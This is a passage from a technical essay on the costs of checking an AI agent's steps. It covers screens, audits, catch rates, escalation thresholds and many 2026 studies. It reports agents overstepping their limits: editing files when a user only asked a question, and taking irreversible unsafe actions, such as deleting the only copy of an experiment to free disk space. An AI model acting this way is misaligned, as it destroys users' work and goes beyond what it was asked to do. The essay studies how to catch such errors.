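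Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, got a less favourable result in customer-service conversations with simulated users. Simply capping the number of questions at one, two or three reduced the demand on the user's attention by 73%, 52% and 36%, but lowered the task score by 7.1, 4.0 and 2.8 points out of 100. Questions beyond the third raised the score by about 1.8 points per unit of attention. This is a measured shadow price of attention, so a cap of three suits users who would give up more than about 1.8 points to save a unit.

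In a follow-up with three GPT models, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues combined an adapted value-of-information rule with the same caps. This did not reduce the attention cost. The agent asked roughly as many questions as one with only a cap, but a separate model rated its questions less useful, and its task score was 4.6 points lower at equal attention cost.

The two set-ups measure value differently. Dong and colleagues' agent estimates the gain in the final result, so a question about a diagnosis worth 10 points counts for more than one about an animal worth 1. The adapted rule scores only how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation. By that measure, learning a customer's favourite colour can be worth as much as learning whether the customer wants a refund. The rule's estimates did not correlate with the judged usefulness of the questions it approved,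 and 82% of its best questions passed the threshold.

The tasks and baselines also differed. Dong and colleagues used multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions and compared their method with fixed numbers of questions and tuned confidence thresholds. In the customer-service conversations, the agent could ask anything and look up many answers itself, and the baseline was the same model choosing its own questions under a cap. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues say their experiment does not test the method in its original setting. But it shows that a poor estimate of value can be worse than none, so a team that can't estimate how much a question would improve the final result should start with a cap and let the model choose its questions.

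## Estimate the error rates and costs

A team has to estimate the inputs to these models, mostly from the logs of earlier runs. If reviewers checked only flagged steps in those runs, the logs don't record the errors that the screen missed, and the screen's hit rate looks too high.

### Errors that never reach the log

In 1,000 runs of the running example, 1,000 of the 50,000 steps are wrong. The screen flags 700 of these and the check catches 560, so the log contains 560 errors, all of them flagged, and the screen's hit rate appears to be 100%. If users later report a tenth of the 440 errors that escaped, 14 in flagged steps and 30 in unflagged ones, the log will contain 604 errors, 574 of them flagged. The hit rate then appears to be 95% instead of the true 70%, and the agent's error rate appears to be 1.2% instead of 2%.

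Checking more flagged steps doesn't help a team estimate how many errors it missed among the unflagged ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from the selected items alone can't put any useful limit on what the selection missed. For example, two sets of runs could have identical flagged steps, with every unflagged step right in one set and wrong in the other. The team would have the same data in both cases, so any method that is always valid has to allow for the possibility that every unflagged step is wrong.

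Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example with 500 patients, 100 of whom have abnormal scans. Of these 100, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if those patients are typical of their groups, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan detects only 57% of cancers. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

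A related bias arises when different groups get different reference tests. In a study of lung scans described in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive X-ray. For the other 74, the researchers relied on a weaker standard, the absence of later signs of a clot. A team introduces the same bias if it has a person examine every flagged step but counts an unflagged step as correct whenever nobody complains.

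### Audit a random sample of unflagged steps

The remedy is to pick unflagged steps at random and examine each one closely enough to settle whether it is right. Suppose a team audits 200 and finds 2 errors, a rate of 1%. A run has 44.4 unflagged steps, so the screen misses about 0.444 errors per run. The flagged steps contain 0.7, which the team can estimate well because it checks all of them. The implied hit rate is

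0.7 / (0.7 + 0.444) ≈ 61%.

This estimate is very uncertain. The exact 95% interval for 2 errors in 200 is 0.12% to 3.6%, so the hit rate could be anywhere from 31% to 93%. The estimated hit rate would have been 51% with one more error in the sample and 76% with one fewer.

To decide whether to check unflagged steps, the team needs to know whether their error rate is above the break-even rate of 1.64%. It doesn't need the hit rate. The interval includes 1.64%, so the 200 audits don't show whether the error rate is above break-even.

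If the team instead audits 300 unflagged steps and finds no errors, the upper limit on their error rate, with 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

This is good evidence that unflagged steps aren't worth checking when L is 100, but poor evidence that the screen misses nothing. An error rate of 1% among unflagged steps would still mean 0.44 missed errors per run and a hit rate of 61%. Even at the example's true rate of 0.68%, 13% of such audits would find no errors. In a starker case from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 1% of items are relevant and an audit shows that the missed ones make up at most 0.5% of all items, so the selection could still be missing half of the relevant items.

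To show that the hit rate is at least 90%, the team would need about 1,700 audits without an error. Higher stakes also require more audits. At L = 1,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.16%, and the team would need about 1,900 clean audits to justify skipping the unflagged steps. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no audit plan can avoid this growth. Ruling out m missed items in an unflagged pool of N takes on the order of N/m audits, even if the plan adapts as it goes and also examines every flagged item.

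The team must choose the screen and its threshold before it sees the audit results. If it uses the errors it finds to improve the screen, it needs a fresh sample to measure the revised screen.

A team can also sample the more doubtful steps more heavily, as long as it then weights the results to reflect each group's true share of the steps. In the five-band example, the middle band holds half of the missed errors but less than a quarter of the unflagged steps. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tested three automated judges this way, on ten runs each. One judge looked for agents that edited files when the user had only asked a question. It missed no cases, but only 55% of its positive verdicts were right after weighting. In all three disagreements with the human reviewers, the agent had edited only comments or documentation. The paper warns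 that ten runs can reveal a badly miscalibrated judge but are too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

### Measure the check itself

The audit assumes that the auditor is always right. An ordinary check isn't, so its rejection rate is a poor estimate of the error rate. In the running example the check rejects 6.5% of steps, more than three times the share that are wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction, which in the present notation is

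p = (rejection rate − f) / (s − f) = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05) = 0.02.

When errors are rare, this correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate f. If f is 5%, a team that believed it was 6% would estimate p at 0.7%, and one that believed it was 4% would get 3.3%. A safer method is to count only the errors that rework confirms, 16 per 1,000 checked steps, and divide by the catch rate s. That also gives 2%, and a small mistake in s changes the estimate only slightly.

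The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct steps that the check rejects. On flagged steps, it rejects 245 of 4,900 correct steps, so f is 5%. This is easy to confuse with the share of rejections that are mistaken, which is 245 of 805, or 30%. Using 30% for f would raise the break-even rate to 3.2% and make checking every step look wasteful. The remaining inputs are easier to estimate. Computing bills and reviewers' hours give c and k, and the time spent on genuine and needless rework gives r and a. The share of steps flagged, 11.2%, is close to g because nearly all steps are correct.

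*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring reviewers' catch rate by inserting known-bad outputs among the items awaiting approval and recording how many they catch, along with their workload. If reviewers catch 32 of 40 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with an interval from 64% to 91%. Checking every step requires a catch rate of at least 65.5%, which is just inside that interval, so 40 seeded errors are slightly too few to be confident that the rate is high enough. Catching 80 of 100 would narrow the interval to 71–87%. Someone has to remove any seeded errors the reviewers miss before those errors do damage.

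Like the errors inserted to test Jev, seeded errors can't be used to measure p, because the team decides how many to insert. They may also be easier to spot than the agent's own errors, and they cover only the kinds of failure that somebody thought of. If either problem makes the measured catch rate too high, dividing confirmed errors by it will underestimate p.

A single accuracy figure cannot replace s and f. In the running example, a check that accepts every step is right 98% of the time, while the useful check is right only 94.7% of the time. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found this problem in a program that uses logs to detect whether an agent verified its work. The program disagreed with human labels in 14 of 81 cases. Since 75 of the human labels were "no", a program that always returned "no" would have disagreed in only 6. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement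 beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.29. Twelve of the 14 disagreements occurred because the program counted any repeated use of a calculator as verification.

The two rates also have to come from the same setting. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that an automated auditor can reach any catch rate by blocking more. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tests each verifier on both correct and incorrect work, because a fall in false alarms alone could mean either better judgement or more reluctance to object. It finds that earlier rounds of auditing and repair make verifiers more lenient, which is a reason to test a check at the point in the process where it will run.

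### How well models find an agent's first mistake

Published measurements can provide a starting point. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,423 agent runs with 44,341 steps in software engineering, computer use and science. Annotators marked the first mistake in each failed run, counting only decisions that were wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. Pairs of annotators agreed well on whether a run contained a mistake (kappa of 0.77) and on where it was (0.73).

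Six language models then judged the same runs. The last column below follows from their precision and recall.

| Judge | Exact first mistake found, software | Exact first mistake found, computer use | Failed software runs flagged | Correct software runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 71% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 32% | 17% |
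| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 66% | 39% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 74% | 55% |

No judge found the exact step in more than a third of these runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it in 48.7% of the failed software runs, so a judge is more useful for choosing a stretch of the run to review than for picking one step. On the shorter science runs, the best judge found the exact step 63% of the time.

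The judges differed mostly in how readily they flagged a run. GPT-5.5 was 1.5 times as likely to flag a failed software run as a correct one, and Claude Opus 4.6 was 1.9 times as likely. The screen in the running example is 7 times as likely to flag a wrong step as a correct one. Ratios for runs and steps aren't directly comparable, but a team shouldn't assume a ratio of 7 without measuring it. Newer or specialised models may do better. Rahman and colleagues trained a small verifier on such annotations, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges.

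Their labels also show why p is hard to summarise in one number. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If those rates held throughout a long run, 4.8% of its steps would be wrong, which is higher than the 3.0% rate of fresh mistakes. Because wrong steps cluster together, an audit should draw its steps from many runs. A sample of two hundred steps from ten runs could easily include one disastrous run or none, and the estimate of p would vary accordingly.

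#### What an error loses

The escape cost L depends on how often the agent recovers. In the same data, agents went on to solve 72% of software tasks after a first mistake but only 19% of computer-use tasks, though Rahman and colleagues treat this contrast as tentative. If a failed run loses 350 and a recovered one loses nothing, L is 98 for software tasks and 284 for computer-use tasks. In the running example, selective checking is best when L is 98, and full checking is best when L is 284.

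A team that counts only failed tasks can also miss losses. An audit of the runs, including those scored as solved, found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. In one solved run, the agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment.

### Check the calibration of scores

A screen that gives error probabilities also needs a calibration test, because comparing miscalibrated scores with p* puts the threshold in the wrong place. A team can test calibration by grouping audited steps by score and comparing each group's average score with its actual error rate.

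DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work this out for a model that can act on its own prediction or pass the decision to a person. A wrong action costs R times as much as the person's labor. With probability q of being right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − q)·R, in units of labor, and escalating costs 1. The model should therefore escalate when q is below

1 − 1/R.

At R = 4, the threshold is 75%. This is Deming's ratio restated as the chance of being right, assuming the person never errs.

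They also prove that the expected cost rises with the size of any constant bias in the probabilities. If a model overstates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points, a threshold of 75% on its stated chance is really a threshold of 65% on the true chance. If the true chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100% and R = 4, the best policy costs 0.75 per decision. A bias of 10 points adds 0.04 to that cost, and a bias of 20 points adds 0.16, because a larger bias affects more decisions and makes the mistakes worse.

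The researchers measured the thresholds eight models use in practice by giving the models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each prompt included a hint with a stated accuracy. A model's threshold is the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The last column gives the R for which that threshold would be optimal.

| Model | Threshold | Optimal if R is |
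|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

These prompts didn't state the costs, so most of the thresholds would be right for some task. But a team that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would drastically change its policy without meaning to. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

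The models' confidence was also unreliable. They overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but individual estimates ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high.

Telling a model that R was 4 and letting it reason at more length raised the share of decisions that matched the optimal policy from 62.0% to 78.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 64.7% to 87.1% for GPT-5-mini. After training on worked calculations, Qwen3.5-9B made almost every decision correctly, even on a type of task it hadn't trained on. Without the hint, however, it made up an accuracy, usually 75–85%, and at R = 4 it was right only 48–68% of the time, though its arithmetic was still correct. Even after a model has learned the rule, someone still has to measure the probability that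 goes into it.

### How reviewer accuracy changes the amount of review

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an assumption about reviewers matters. Sixteen AI systems answered 750 questions about patients' records and stated their confidence in each answer. Answers below a confidence threshold went to a reviewer, whose accuracy the researchers assumed instead of measuring. For each system and each of 31 reliability targets, they used half of the cases to choose the threshold that met the target with the least review, then tested it on the other half.

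The average share of answers sent for review was 76.3% when the reviewer was assumed to be 80% accurate, 53.0% at 90%, and 38.9% at 100%. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case for review. The share falls because a more accurate reviewer can meet the same accuracy target by handling fewer cases. For example, if accepted answers are right 80% of the time and the target is 84%, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time has to handle 40% of the cases, while a perfect reviewer has to handle 20%.

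When reviewers catch fewer errors, a policy that minimises total cost checks fewer steps, whereas a policy with a fixed reliability target checks more. If the catch rate in the running example fell from 80% to 60%, the break-even error rate would rise from 1.64% to 2.18%, so fewer steps would be worth checking. The team would then have to accept more errors or find better reviewers.

Chatrath and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a policy still meets its target. For a target of 76%, reviewers had to be at least 68% accurate with Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% accurate with GPT-5.4, although the two systems were almost equally accurate on their own. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did. A confidence threshold can work without calibrated scores if the team sets it from observed results and higher scores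 mean fewer errors.

Their results also show the danger of choosing and testing a threshold on the same data. When they aimed exactly at the target on the first half of the cases, only 46% of policies passed a strict test on the second half. Aiming five points higher raised this to 95%.

### Which mistakes change the policy

In the next table, the running example's values are true, but the team gets one input wrong. The team then chooses the policy with the lowest estimated cost, with the screen's threshold held fixed.

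| Mistaken estimate | Policy chosen | Expected cost per run | Actual cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Check flagged steps | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| Error rate (p) of 1% | Check flagged steps | 32.4 | 56.1 |
| Error rate of 6.5% | Check all | 139.7 | 86.3 |
| Hit rate (h) of 95% | Check flagged steps | 37.4 | 56.1 |
| Hit rate of 25% | Check all | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Catch rate (s) of 95% | Check flagged steps | 46.2 | 56.1 |
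| Catch rate of 50% | Check flagged steps | 76.1 | 56.1 |
| Escape cost (L) of 20 | Check none | 20 | 100 |
| Escape cost of 50 | Check flagged steps | 34.1 | 56.1 |
| Escape cost of 300 | Check all | 126.3 | 86.3 |

The team keeps the right policy for any estimate of p between 0.33% and 4.5%, of h above 30%, of s above 14%, and of L between 22 and 226. A wrong estimate within these ranges makes the budget forecast inaccurate but doesn't change the policy. Using the check's 6.5% rejection rate as the error rate would change the policy. Using the 95% hit rate from the biased log would not, but it would understate the policy's cost by a third.

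The catch rate matters much less when deciding whether to check flagged steps than when deciding whether to check every step, because flagged steps are wrong so often that even a poor check is worthwhile. The escape cost is harder to measure, and a wrong value can lead the team to check far too many steps or far too few.

The estimates of p and h can also both be wrong, because errors that the screen misses raise the true p and lower the true h. At the pessimistic end of the range from the audit that found 2 errors in 200, the error rate is 4.6% and the hit rate is 31%. The lower hit rate alone wouldn't change the policy, and the higher error rate alone would make selective and full checking about equally expensive. With both, selective checking costs 185 per run and full checking costs 117. If these rates were the true ones, 300 more audits, each at five times the cost of an ordinary check,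 would lead the team to switch to full checking, and the savings would cover the cost of the audits within 23 runs.

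## Test the policy against the alternatives

In the running example, the model's forecast cost per run is 56.1 for checking flagged steps, 86.25 for checking every step and 100 for checking none. A team can test such a forecast by trying the policies on real work, but the test is fair only if it includes other ways the team could have spent the same money.

### What a fair trial compares

A trial should compare selective checking with checking nothing, checking every step, and checking the same number of steps chosen at random or at regular intervals. The screen flags 5.6 steps per run, and checking 5.6 random steps would lower the cost only from 100 to 98.5, so nearly all of the screen's saving comes from choosing the right steps. A trial that compared selective checking only with no checking could not show this, because the gain might come from checking any steps, not from choosing the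 right ones.

The team could also spend the money on a stronger first attempt, by using a better model or letting the same model reason for longer. Selective checking costs 12.1 per run for the screen, the checks and the rework, and undetected errors cost another 44. If spending 12.1 more on the agent would cut its error rate from 2% to below 0.88%, the team should spend the money there and check nothing. Researchers often leave such costs out. According to *AI Agents That Matter*, a review of how the field evaluates agents, a narrow focus on accuracy has led to needlessly complex and costly agents, and to mistaken conclusions about what made them more accurate.

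The comparison has to include the cost of running the screen on every step. The team needs to measure coverage, or how often the agent acts at all, alongside harm, because a gate that declines everything causes no harm. The team should also set its thresholds on tasks that it doesn't use in the comparison.

A trial must also be large enough to detect the difference between policies. If errors are independent, about 60 runs under each policy give an 80% chance of detecting the running example's difference between 100 and 56.1. Many published trials measure the share of tasks solved, and differences in that share are much smaller. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 76% to 77.7%, a trial would need almost 10,000 tasks per policy, or fewer if it runs both policies on the same tasks.

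A trial tests the model best if someone writes down the forecast beforehand, as in the GPT-6 Astra checkpoint trial. The explanations below came after the results, so they are weaker evidence for the model.

### Few checks or many on coding tasks

In their main trial, Zou and colleagues ran MiniMax-M2.7 on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For selective checking, the small model Qwen3.5-4B decided which steps to check and chose among the alternative actions.

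| Policy | Tasks solved | Steps checked | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Every step, checked by MiniMax-M2.7 itself | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 100% | 3.35 |
| Every step, checked by the small model | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 100% | 2.26 |
| Selected steps, small model before training | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 12.61% | 1.20 |
| Selected steps, small model after training | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 3.43% | 1.09 |
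| Three whole attempts, MiniMax-M2.7 picks one | 75.85% ± 0.87 | – | 3.50 |

The costs clearly differ, but the difference in success rates could be due to chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, the 1.73-point gain from selective checking has a 95% interval from about −1 to 4.5. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, selective checking raised the success rate from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the cost. Averaged over the two agents, the gain is 1.7 points with a standard error of about 0.6, so some improvement is likely.

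That calculation accounts for variation between runs but not the choice of tasks. It may also slightly overstate the method's performance, because Zou and colleagues chose MiniMax-M2.7's thresholds on 202 of the same 500 tasks, and the 77.20% comes from the best of four versions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they used one untuned threshold throughout.

The case against checking every step is stronger because it rests on the amount of computing required. If we take the averages at face value, selective checking used as much computing as 5.2 unchecked runs for each additional task it solved, while checking every step with the small model used as much as about 135. A team would have to value a solved task very highly to justify that much computing, and selective checking solved at least as many tasks.

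These costs leave out the small model, which scores an action at each of about 46 steps per task. That amounts to setting k, the cost of the screen, to zero. Including it would hardly help the case for checking every step, where the small model has even more actions to score. But it would raise the cost of selective checking above 1.09 times that of no checking, by an amount the trial doesn't measure.

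#### A check that compares alternatives

A check in this trial picks one of several candidate actions. If the selector always recognises the best one, the check's value is the expected quality of the best candidate minus that of a single attempt. For example, an agent that gets a step right 60% of the time would get it right 94% of the time with three independent attempts and a perfect selector. If the agent makes the same mistake in every attempt, choosing among them gains nothing, whereas an ordinary check could still have rejected the step. The catch rate therefore depends on both how varied the agent's attempts are and how well the selector judges them.

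Poor judgement seems to be the larger problem for whole attempts. At least one of three attempts succeeded on 82.2% of tasks, but the one MiniMax-M2.7 picked succeeded on only 75.85%.

Checking more steps may reduce success. On the 202-task subset, Zou and colleagues varied the threshold for one trained version. That version solved 72.28% of tasks when it checked 0.47% of steps, but only 67.16% when it checked every step. Without checks, the agent solved 68.48%, plus or minus 3.48 points, so the drop could be partly chance.

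The version of the model in which rework sometimes spoils a correct step predicts a fall, but the basic model does not, because it assumes that a false alarm only wastes effort. Here, the selector spoils a step when it replaces a good action with a worse one. Zou and colleagues suggest that this happens because they trained the selector on very different candidates, while one agent's proposals may differ only subtly.

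The model treats the error rate, p, as fixed, but in a preliminary study the checking procedure changed how the agent worked, especially as it moved from exploring the code to repairing it. The researchers told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it for varied ones. The success rate fell to 70.2% with three proposals and 69.2% with five, more than five points below the rate without checks. Each figure comes from a single run, but the drop is larger than the usual variation.

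Checks can also shorten a run by keeping the agent out of dead ends, but the model has no term for this saving. When MiniMax-M2.7 checked every step itself, its runs shortened from 46 steps to 39, or by 17%. Zou and colleagues calculate that runs would have to shorten by 66% to offset the checks, or by 42% if the verifier were free. With 5% of steps checked, they would have to shorten by only 9% and 3%, respectively.

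#### The missing comparison

The main trial has no group in which the agent checks a random 3.43% of its steps, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the screen. The nearest evidence is from the preliminary study, where the agent solved eight more tasks with checks only in the closing phase than with checks at every fifth step. This result is plausible under the model because an error in the closing phase has no later steps that could correct it, so its escape cost, L, is higher. But the results barely test that explanation, because eight tasks is a small difference between single runs. With checks only in the exploring, repairing or validating phase, the agent solved between 76.0% and 76.4% of tasks, which is within three tasks of the closing-phase result.

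### Why verifying everything still let harm through

Wang and colleagues tested their value-of-information gate on ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tools for tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. The agent relied on stored facts, and in many cases the researchers changed the simulated world without telling the agent, so that some of those facts were out of date. They ran each of 640 cases with three sets of random verifier errors. The harm and coverage figures below exclude 40 cases in which the agent's first proposal was wrong for other reasons.

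| Policy | Cases with a harmful action approved | Verification cost | Cases in which the agent acted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Always verify | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| Checks chosen in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| Value-of-information gate | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

Always verifying had the highest cost and still approved more than a third of the harmful proposals, because the policy had no test for whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It called the available verifiers, starting with the cheapest, until none remained or the budget ran out. It then went ahead unless something the action depended on was still unknown or impossible to check.

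Suppose a stored fact has a 30% chance of being wrong and the only verifier is right 70% of the time. If the verifier confirms the fact, the chance that it is wrong falls to 15.5%. If the verifier contradicts it, the chance rises to 50%. The gate allowed at most a 5% chance of serious loss, so if an error would be serious, it would block the action after either result. A policy with no such test can go ahead after either result. In the model, the verifier's result has no value because it doesn't change the action.

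The model would therefore have predicted that harmful actions would get through. But the comparison is a poor test of selective checking, because the two policies differ in how they use the results as well as in how many checks they make. A fairer comparison would use a policy that checks everything and then applies the gate's risk test.

The policy that chooses its checks in advance is a fairer comparison, because it has the same beliefs, prices and reliability figures as the gate. In the table, the gate caused no more harm than this policy and spent 33.9% less, because it chose each check after seeing the previous result. With two other agents, it saved 42.3% and 58.9%. The 58.9% saving was with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where the share of tasks completed also fell from 74.8% to 70.2%.

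The narrow error bars reflect only the verifiers' random mistakes, so they are of little use for predicting results on new tasks. The gate's results were identical in all three repetitions. Zero approvals among 400 harmful proposals would be consistent with a true approval rate of up to 0.7% if the proposals were independent, but many are variations on the same scenarios, so the true rate could be higher.

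Wang and colleagues also tested the gate on 500 cases in which an error would cause a large loss, and it approved no harmful actions. When they removed the size of the loss from its calculation, it approved harmful actions in 64.2% of the cases.

#### Comparing total cost

The researchers ran a separate simulation of 2,000 cases, with more facts to verify and verifiers that varied in price and quality. They combined losses and checking costs into one total, as the model requires.

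| Policy | Harmful actions | Verification cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 14.2% | 0 | 0.68 |
| Always verify | 0.55% | 14.25 | 0.89 |
| Checks chosen in advance | 1.1% | 3.75 | 0.46 |
| Checks chosen one at a time | 1.2% | 4.01 | 0.42 |
| Exact solution of the model | 1.7% | 2.55 | 0.38 |

Always verifying allowed the least harm but had the highest total cost. The exact solution had the lowest total cost, although it allowed about three times as much harm as always verifying. These results agree with the model, but partly because the simulation uses the same kinds of costs and probabilities as the policies it tests.

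The researchers ran a harder test in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps, where they recalibrated the gate but did not retrain it. They ran each of 100 tasks with accurate memories and again with outdated ones.

| Policy | Runs with harm | Tasks completed | Verification cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 19.5% | 35.5% | 0 |
| Value-of-information gate | 10.0% | 28.0% | 2.09 |
| Always verify | 8.5% | 11.0% | 5.60 |

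Taken at face value, these averages imply that the gate is better than no checking if the loss from a harmful action exceeds 22 units of verification plus 0.8 of the value of a completed task. Always verifying is better than the gate only if that loss exceeds 234 units plus 11 times the value of a completed task. As the model predicts, the best policy is no checks at low stakes, selective checks at middle stakes and full checks at high stakes. These boundaries are rough, since the 95% interval for harm is 6.0% to 14.5% with the gate and 5.0% to 13.0% with full verification.

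### A second look or a longer first attempt

Neither of those trials tested spending the same money on the agent's first attempt instead. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) made that comparison in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, using a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to answer single questions. The model's first attempt could use up to 4,096 tokens. A screen then decided which answers got a second call, also of up to 4,096 tokens, in which the model had to test its answer in at least two ways and change it only if a test failed. They compared this policy with a single attempt of up to 8,192 tokens.

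The table gives the share of right answers, with the average number of tokens per question in parentheses. MATH500 and GSM8K contain math problems, and CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Questions | Short attempt only | Always verify | Verify selectively | Longer first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 59.0% (4,313) | 75.5% (8,125) | 76.3% (7,104) | 76.0% (5,124) |
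| GSM8K | 93.4% (1,180) | 93.4% (2,932) | 94.5% (1,335) | 94.5% (1,157) |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.5% (2,234) | 72.3% (4,794) | – | – |

Selective verification was at least as accurate as always verifying and used fewer tokens. On GSM8K, it was 1.06 points more accurate (95% interval 0.53 to 1.63). On MATH500, its 0.8-point advantage could be due to chance (−0.1 to 1.7).

The longer first attempt matched selective verification on both sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH500, while using fewer tokens. On GSM8K, the two differed by 0.08 points, with an interval from −0.91 to 0.80. On MATH500, each additional correct answer took about 4,800 extra tokens with the longer attempt and 16,100 with selective verification.

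The error rate, p, explains this. On MATH500, 45.4% of the short attempts hit the limit and were cut off. Only 11.9% of those were right, compared with 98.2% of the attempts that finished, so the cut-off attempts contained almost 98% of the errors. A rule that flagged exactly those attempts would have had a hit rate of 98% and a false-flag rate of 9%, far better than the screen in the running example. But that accuracy would have come from a cause of error that the team could remove, and doubling the limit removed much of it.

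The model would have predicted this if someone had worked out how a longer attempt changes p. On GSM8K, the higher limit even reduced average token use, because fewer attempts needed an extra call to extract an answer.

The trial doesn't show whether selective verification would still help after a longer first attempt. About 24% of the MATH500 answers were still wrong after the longer attempt, and the causes of those errors may be harder to detect than a missing ending. Dip and colleagues recommend setting the length of the first attempt before adding a screen, and using selective verification where a team needs explicit checks or has to control changes to answers. That order makes sense, but a full test would combine selective verification with the longer first attempt.

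#### When verification spoils right answers

The same results show why always verifying did badly outside MATH500. The change in accuracy equals the share of answers that verification corrects minus the share it makes wrong. We can use the published figures to calculate both rates and the error probability above which verification improves accuracy. This threshold applies even if verification takes no extra time or compute.

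| Questions | Wrong at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Verification helps above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 41.0% | 46% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 19% | 1.3% | 6.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 23.5% | 7.5% | 7.8% | 51% |

The last column assumes that the rates at which verification corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones don't depend on how doubtful the answers are. This is only roughly true, but the thresholds still separate the groups that verification helped from those it harmed. Attempts that finished were wrong 1.8% of the time on MATH500 and 4.3% on GSM8K, below the thresholds, and always verifying made both groups slightly less accurate. Attempts that ran out of room before finishing were wrong more than 80% of the time, and verification helped greatly.

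On CommonsenseQA, verification would help only if an answer were more likely wrong than right. Taking the most common of five answers raised accuracy there from 76.5% to 78.4%, but used about five times as many tokens as one attempt.

The screen can be simple. A screen that used only basic facts, such as whether the attempt finished and how long it was, reached 75.9% on MATH500, compared with 76.3% for a trained language model. Perfectly choosing which answers to verify would have reached only 77.7% with the same number of verifications, so a team would have to improve the verification or the first attempt to do much better.

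### Where to spend a fixed number of checks

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared their placement of checks with random and evenly spaced placement, which the coding trial had not done. All three placements had the same budget and the same way of choosing verifiers. A language model had divided each task into a network of subtasks, each passing its result to others.

To decide where to put checks, they introduced errors at each point in more than 100 networks and measured how much worse the final result became. They changed instructions, removed earlier context and replaced outputs with faulty ones. Errors in the last subtask did the most damage, because nothing after it could correct them. Errors in the first subtask did the next most damage, since a misunderstanding there can affect everything that follows. Among the subtasks in between, those that combined several inputs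 were more vulnerable than the others. Their rule checks subtasks in that order until the budget runs out.

Selective checking gave more accurate results than either alternative on instruction-following, math and coding tasks. The escape cost explains this advantage, and the model would have predicted it, because if errors in some steps do more damage, a fixed number of checks should go to those steps. The result is evidence that the choice of steps matters, but Ro and colleagues give no error bars.

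Their rule also leaves out how often the agent makes an error, because introducing one shows only how much damage it does. The model ranks steps by the probability of an error times the loss it would cause, so a subtask where errors do a lot of damage may not be worth checking if the agent almost always gets it right.

The complete system was 18.3% more accurate on average than one without checks. Some of its verifiers use a model with 70 billion parameters to criticise the work of one with 8 billion. The trial's main comparisons don't include the obvious alternative of letting the larger model do the most vulnerable subtasks itself.

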